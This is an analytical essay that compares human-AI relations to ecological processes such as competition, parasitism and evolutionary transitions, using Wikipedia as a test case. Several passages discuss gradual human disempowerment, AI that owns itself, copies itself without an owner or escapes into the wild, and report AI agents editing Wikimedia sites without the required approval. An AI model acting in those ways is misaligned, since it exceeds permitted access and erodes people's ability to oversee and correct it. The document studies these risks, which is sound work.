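Humans and AI might merge instead of separating. In a "major evolutionary transition in individuality", separate organisms become parts of a new one that reproduces as a whole, as the ancestors of mitochondria and their host cells did. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that a simple rule could start such a transition. Every person would have an AI device, and parents would have to copy its contents to a new device for each child.

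A child would then inherit both the parents' genes and an AI shaped by the parents' lives. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, selection would act on the pair. Rainey expects this to make people more dependent on their devices, until the pair stays together without the rule.

He illustrates the principle with two strains of bacteria, a red one and a faster-growing green one. His colleagues kept 60 mixed communities in separate wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of them, started two new communities from each and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, green had eliminated red in every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an equal mix, both strains survived.

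Selection on whole communities can therefore keep together partners that would otherwise exclude one another. But the researchers did all the choosing and copying of the communities. Rainey predicts that with further selection the strains would come to need each other, though the experiment didn't show this.

The process would be very slow in people, since 35 human generations take at least about 900 years. Companies replace AI models every few months and run the same model for millions of users. A child might inherit a parent's settings and old conversations, but probably not the model that used them. Selection would have little effect unless these inherited differences changed how many children people had.

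Rainey's later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), adds two other routes. Lasting AI systems that don't reproduce could change which people and groups thrive, though this alone wouldn't create a new individual. AI lineages that do reproduce could form partnerships with humans, as once-independent microbes did.

Businesses might take a faster path. Today they compete but rarely produce offspring that closely resemble them. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, it could copy the system to a new site and recruit people to work with the copy. The copies that spread most reliably would become common. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* suggests that such businesses would tend to hire and keep staff who follow the AI's routines.

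Copying of this kind doesn't have to wait for new human generations, so it could happen much sooner than inheritance through families. Unlike mitochondria, staff can still resign, and owners can change the system. But if a new individual did form, having created AI would not guarantee humans the controlling role. One of the microbes that formed the first complex cells gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential to the new individual but not in control of it.

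## Features of ecosystems that have no counterpart in human-AI relations

The models of competition, invasion and parasitism all rely on organisms being separate individuals that can be counted, need food and die. The ancestors of mitochondria, for example, were separate cells with these features. AI systems, companies and encyclopedias fit this description less well, and each mismatch undermines a particular conclusion. Some of the mismatches could shrink if AI comes to need people less.

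Wikipedia is a useful test case because AI developers use its text and compete with it for readers. According to *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026), volunteers write and correct its 65 million articles, and the non-profit Wikimedia Foundation supports the site.

### What counts as one AI

A population model needs a number of individuals. For AI, this could be the number of running copies, chips, models or firms. Suppose a company makes its software more efficient and replaces three models with one:

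| Unit | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | +100% |
| Chips in use | 100,000 | 80,000 | −20% |
| Models | 3 | 1 | −67% |
| Firms | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Depending on the unit, this AI population has doubled, shrunk or stayed the same.

The choice of unit doesn't always matter. In the competition equations, species 1 can survive if K1 exceeds a12 × K2. Suppose species 1 is people, with K1 = 100, and species 2 is AI, with room for 200 copies and an a12 of 0.4 per copy. The product is 80, so people can survive. If each chip runs ten copies, the same AI amounts to 20 chips with an a12 of 4 per chip, and the product is still 80. Gause could likewise measure *Paramecium* by volume instead of number, because the average cell size stayed about the same.

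The number of copies per chip changes. If engineers fit 20 copies on each chip, the 20 chips run 400 copies. If the copies cause the harm, for example by answering questions that people used to answer, the product rises to 160 and people lose. If the chips cause the harm, by using electricity, the product stays at 80 and people survive. A forecast of exclusion therefore has to count whichever unit causes the harm, chips or copies, and that unit differs between resources.

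InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation linked OpenAI's agents to millions of automated requests. An engineer keeping the servers running needs to know how many requests there were, while a lawyer seeking compensation needs to know only that they trace to one company.

Lo and Zhao define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several individuals. The mixture of helpful and unhelpful behaviour in their model requires these individuals to act independently, and they acknowledge that this may not be the case. Their upper limit on helpfulness, p/c, also depends on what counts as one AI generation, because they measure both p and c per cycle of training and deployment.

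Boudry, citing the engineer Eric Drexler, argues that a single AI product may consist of dozens of models that start on demand, do a brief task and stop, with no lasting entity behind them. Nothing in such a product corresponds to an organism's lifetime.

That could change if agents come to have stable identities and long-term goals. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay expects this soon, because the length of task that agents can handle doubles about every seven months. METR has found even faster doubling among recent models. A long task doesn't give an agent a lasting identity, since its operator can delete it when the task is done. But an agent that kept its own memory, accounts and budget for years would be easy to count.

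Biologists also study organisms that are hard to count. A stand of aspen can have thousands of trunks growing from one root system. An ecologist may count trunks to study shade and root systems to study inheritance. Someone modeling AI can also choose a unit to suit the question, as long as they don't change it halfway through the argument.

### Who keeps what AI earns

When a *Paramecium* eats bacteria, it uses the food to grow and reproduce. The income from AI instead goes to people and companies, so when one group of people loses to AI, another may gain.

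Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured such a loss. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025. For about half a million English Wikipedia articles, they compared visits from search engines before and after the change with search-engine visits to the same articles in German, and then in French.

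Visits to the English Wikipedia articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones, a loss of about 100 million visits a month. The effect on people who saw Google's summaries was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed summaries for only some searches.

Wikipedia lost, but it doesn't follow that humans as a group did. The program that writes the summaries gains nothing it can keep, though an ecologist might record a plus for AI and a minus for Wikipedia. Readers save time, and Google keeps them on its own page, where it can show them advertisements. The discussion site Reddit seems to have gained too. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments and the number of commenters rose there after the summaries appeared.

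The same is true of paid work. Suppose customers who used to pay translators £1 million a year now pay an AI company £400,000, of which it spends £100,000 on electricity. The translators lose £1 million, while the customers save £600,000, the company's owners gain £300,000 and the electricity supplier gains £100,000. The translators may be much worse off, but the money has gone to other people, not to a rival species. Competitive exclusion predicts that a whole population will decline, and a transfer between people is not evidence of that.

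This objection would weaken if AI systems began to keep their earnings. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. A program that controlled a company could use its income to buy more computing power and run more copies of itself, much as *Paramecium* turns food into more *Paramecium*.

Human ownership could also come to mean little. If competition forces a company to spend £95 of every £100 it earns on more AI, its owners get richer on paper, but their position depends on whether they can still take the money out without losing the company.

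However, an AI agent can appear more independent than it is. After Wikipedia's editors banned one agent, it wrote a post about the experience. Its owner later said that he "might have suggested" that it do so, according to Gizmodo. Someone who saw only the post might have thought the agent had its own interests.

### Rules that people can change

The carrying capacities and competition coefficients in the equations are constants. In an earlier example, species 1 died out when its rival's carrying capacity reached 250 but survived, with 25 individuals, when that capacity was 200. Species 1 could save itself if it could impose a tax that lowered the capacity from 250 to 200, but organisms such as rabbits and algae cannot do this. Any conclusion that exclusion is inevitable therefore assumes that people will not change these values either.

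Wikipedia's volunteers and the Wikimedia Foundation have already changed some of the rules they live under. In August 2025, editors gave administrators the power to quickly delete certain AI-generated articles (404 Media, *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*). In March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, they extended a guideline against generating whole new articles with AI to cover AI-generated text in existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use AI to suggest improvements to their own writing.

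The foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta for their heavy use of the articles and limits access for some programs that copy pages in bulk. It has also submitted a court brief, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. Under its proposal, developers could go on training models on copied pages, but chatbots that fetch pages would have to obey the licences. The judge had not decided whether to accept the brief when Rijo wrote in early November.

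The editors can make rules for their own encyclopedia, but they can't decide what Google puts on its search page. That takes courts or legislators, and a developer may be able to avoid one country's law by moving to another. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. The image fits a single decision-maker better than a crowd, because a translator who refuses to use AI can still lose customers to translators who use it.

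People may find it easier to act together than they did in earlier disputes over machines. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI affects are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers of 1811.

Rules also work only if AI systems follow them. Wikimedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses the program and the community approves it. InternetUA reports that the agents the Wikimedia Foundation linked to OpenAI had no such approval, and that some edited its sites anyway. The foundation suspects that their requests contributed to a partial failure of one of its services in May.

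Fines and licences depend on a company that can be held responsible for the AI. If AI had no owner and could pay for its own computing, there would be no one to fine or license, and people would have to rely on technical barriers, as farmers rely on fences. AI could also gain influence over the rules themselves if legislators let it draft and interpret them. Human power to change the rules is the best reason to doubt forecasts based on ecology today, but that power could shrink as AI becomes more independent.

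### Losing influence while living well

Ecologists who study competitive exclusion or virulence often measure harm by deaths, but humans could lose control of their economies and governments to AI without any rise in deaths.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder form of this "relative disempowerment". People remain prosperous, perhaps because they own shares or receive payments from the state, but they have less and less say in what the economy does. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use 60 of them. Later it produces 2,000 units and people control 120. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 60% to 6%.

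If AI decided what factories build while people stayed numerous and healthy, a biologist who measured only people's numbers and health would probably classify the relationship as a mutualism, even though people had lost a great deal of control. Evidence that parasites seldom exterminate their hosts has no bearing on this kind of loss. Neither does evidence that AI needs people alive, because AI could depend on people without giving them a say in decisions, as farmers do with sheep.

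Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural side of AI displacing humans with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and share it more widely, while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. The comparison supports the claim that a culture can flourish and still have little influence, but it is poor evidence that people can become marginal without suffering, because colonisation also brought war, disease and the loss of land.

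Wikipedia's editors could lose influence in a similar way while the number of articles kept growing. Suppose 100 people a day look up the safe dose of a medicine. If they all read the Wikipedia article, an editor who corrects a mistake reaches all of them. If 70 of them instead ask a chatbot trained on last year's version, the correction reaches only 30, even though the article is as good as ever. To detect the change, researchers would have to measure how many readers a correction reaches and how soon.

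Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that relative disempowerment could lead to an absolute form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, because people who have lost their influence can't easily prevent a later loss of land, food or energy. Death rates would then be a valid measure of harm, but they would rise only after people had lost the means to respond.

Biologists also have measures that would detect the problem earlier. Some parasitic flatworms stop the snails they live in from breeding. An infected snail may live for years, but the energy that would have gone into its eggs goes to the flatworms. Biologists could detect this by measuring where the snails' energy goes, but not by counting live snails. For humans, a comparable measure would be the share of a country's output that people can still direct to purposes they choose.

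### Whether institutions can start again

European rabbits became resistant to myxoma virus because survivors passed on their resistance to their young. This process needs many hosts, many deaths and many births. There is no large population of Wikipedias in which the vulnerable ones die and the resistant ones multiply, so people will have to invent any defences Wikipedia has against AI.

Nobody can bring back an extinct species such as the Guam flycatcher, but people can restart a failed institution if they still have its records and know how it worked. Wikipedia's licence, for example, lets anyone copy the articles and set up a rival encyclopedia.

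In 2012, most editors of Wikitravel, a company-owned online travel guide, left and took their material to Wikivoyage, which the Wikimedia Foundation hosts. Wikivoyage is still active.

Copying an encyclopedia's text does not guarantee the copy an active community. In 2002 contributors to the Spanish Wikipedia set up a copy called Enciclopedia Libre, which by September 2023 had 3,921 registered users but only one active user. Text can also survive in a new encyclopedia without the community that wrote it. Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia launched in 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, reuses many Wikipedia articles.

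A recent essay in The Economist starts from the premise that people will never again build a volunteer project as large as Wikipedia. *Wikipedia relied on a web that sent readers back* (O'Shei, 2026) explains why this might be true. Editors could see that millions of people read their work, and some of those readers became editors. If most people get their answers from chatbots, a new encyclopedia would have few readers to recruit as editors.

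This explanation is plausible, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found stronger evidence of a loss of readers than of a decline in editing. After ChatGPT's release, articles that resembled its output lost more readers than other articles did.

Wikivoyage also had the advantage that experienced editors moved there together, which might not happen in a later attempt. If they had given up editing ten years earlier, few might have come. An institution that is easy to restart soon after it fails can therefore become very hard to restart once its members have lost their skills and found other things to do.

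Institutions could also become more like organisms if businesses used AI to copy themselves, as Rainey imagines in a later paper. Natural selection would then act on them more strongly than it does on universities or newspapers today.

### Time to adapt

Many hosts and parasites have evolved in response to each other over a very long time, but humans and AI have no such history.

People can adapt without evolving, by learning and making rules, but this also takes time. Kulveit and colleagues call the result cultural "antibodies" and note how slowly people learned to recognise the dangers of spam and social media addiction. In 2023, Wikipedia volunteers formed a group to remove bad AI-generated text. The policy on rapid deletion came in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to 404 Media, the case for it was that anyone could produce bogus articles far faster than editors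 could remove them. A warning for editors who paste in chatbot text followed in September 2026.

The lack of a shared history weakens any prediction about where selection will eventually lead. One is that AI will settle at a moderate level of harm, as some parasites do. Another is that selection will fill the world with AI that disregards people.

Lo and Zhao calculated how long selection might take in three examples after human control ends, assuming 50 AI generations per human generation. Depending on the example, the AI population took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to the favoured mixture of behaviour. At 25 years per human generation, even the fastest case takes 300 years, and developers would have redesigned their systems many times by then.

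This objection applies least to the invasion model, because it describes species with no shared history, such as rats and the birds of the islands they reach.

An independent AI might also need much less time than Lo and Zhao's examples suggest. If it could produce a new generation every day, 2,200 generations would take about six years. People would still need years to train a judge or pass a law.

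AI could also speed up human defences. Boudry expects people to use docile AI to hunt down any AI that escapes and reproduces in the wild. This would narrow the gap in speed, but people would then depend on the docile AI to recognise threats and stay docile. They would still need a way to check its work without relying on the same system.

### Economic and political explanations

Economists and political scientists can explain many of the same losses without biology, for example by studying principals and agents. A principal relies on an agent who knows more about the task and may want something different. A person searching for medical information wants the most reliable answer. Google wants to give a good answer too, but it also earns money by keeping the person on a page with advertisements. This approach predicts more trouble where the principal can't check the agent's work, as when politicians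 can't judge an AI system's advice.

The agent here can be a company with its own interests, such as Google or OpenAI, so the explanation doesn't depend on whether AI has goals. Boudry argues that today's systems have no interests of their own, and that may be right.

Economists who study competition between firms ask whether one product replaces another or increases demand for it. News aggregators mostly increased demand for the news sites they linked to. When Google News became unavailable in Spain, visits to Spanish publishers fell. AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results, reduced visits to Wikipedia but increased activity on Reddit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Reddit gained because the summaries made it more visible. Reddit rarely appeared near the top of ordinary results, but it is among the sites that the summaries cite most often.

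An ecologist could call AI a parasite of Wikipedia and a mutualist of Reddit. Those labels would describe the outcomes correctly but not explain them. The economic explanation also suggests a remedy, making links to the sources more prominent.

Wikipedia is also a public good, because people can read it without helping to write it or pay for it. Readers therefore have the same reason as AI developers to leave the work and expense to others, and they had it long before chatbots existed.

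| Approach | Why Wikipedia loses | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Principal and agent | Google's aims differ from those of readers, who can't easily check its answers | Independent tests of the answers, and penalties for bad ones |
| Competition between firms | A summary replaces a visit | More prominent links, or payment for content |
| Public goods | Readers and developers benefit without contributing | Fees, taxes or donations |
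| Parasitism | AI uses the articles and reduces the supply of future editors | Blocking access, or making AI depend more on Wikipedia's survival |

In political accounts, people's influence also depends on what others need from them. This dependence is the basis of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes, and Mohseni's bargaining model uses it too. Neither the argument nor the model requires AI to reproduce or evolve.

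The economic and political approaches have an advantage when companies run the AI, because they deal directly with prices, contracts, votes and laws. For example, Google's advertising revenue would be more useful than the theory of virulence for predicting what the company will do next year. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their ecological model doesn't derive AI's effects on people from production, consumption or the allocation of resources, and that the organisations that develop and deploy AI may change how selection works.

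### What ecology predicts that the other approaches do not

Some predictions that seem to come from ecology have close equivalents in economics. A parasite that needs its host for a long time tends to do it less harm, just as a shop that relies on regular customers has reason to treat them well. Similarly, a parasite with several host species can wipe out one of them, and a company with several suppliers can let one go bankrupt.

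Ecology adds more when something spreads without anyone owning it or intending it to spread. Suppose a chatbot invents a claim and a source for it, and an editor adds both to a Wikipedia article. Other websites copy the article, and someone who reads the claim on one of those sites adds it to another article. None of these people is trying to spread a falsehood, and nobody makes money from this particular one.

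The formula for a parasite's spread applies here. Suppose a false claim stays in an article for ten days and other websites copy it at a rate of 0.3 a day, so each article produces three copies. If each copy has a 20% chance of putting the claim into another Wikipedia article, R0 is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A hundred such articles would lead to 60 more, then 36, and the claims would gradually disappear.

If editors took 20 days to remove each claim, there would be six copies and R0 would be 1.2. A hundred articles would then lead to 120 more, then 144. With half that delay, the spread would die out on its own. An economist who weighed the cost of each deletion against the harm it prevented could easily miss this threshold, unless they counted the claims that each article passes on.

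The ecological model also predicts that removing every instance of a claim from Wikipedia may not be enough, because copies on other websites can bring it back. These copies act as a reservoir, like the tolerant frogs that keep the chytrid fungus in circulation. Researchers could test this by finding out where people who reintroduce a deleted claim had read it. If most had asked a chatbot and had never seen a copy, the cause would be the chatbot that keeps producing the claim, and faster deletion would do less to stop it.

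If AI copied itself without an owner, economic models would lose much of their advantage over ecological ones, because there would be no company to compete with, sue or pay. It would matter more how many computers the AI could use, how quickly people removed it and where it could survive. A practical test is whether a system stops when its operator stops paying for it. If it does, people can still influence it through prices and contracts, but if it keeps running and making copies, a model of a spreading population is likely to be the better guide.
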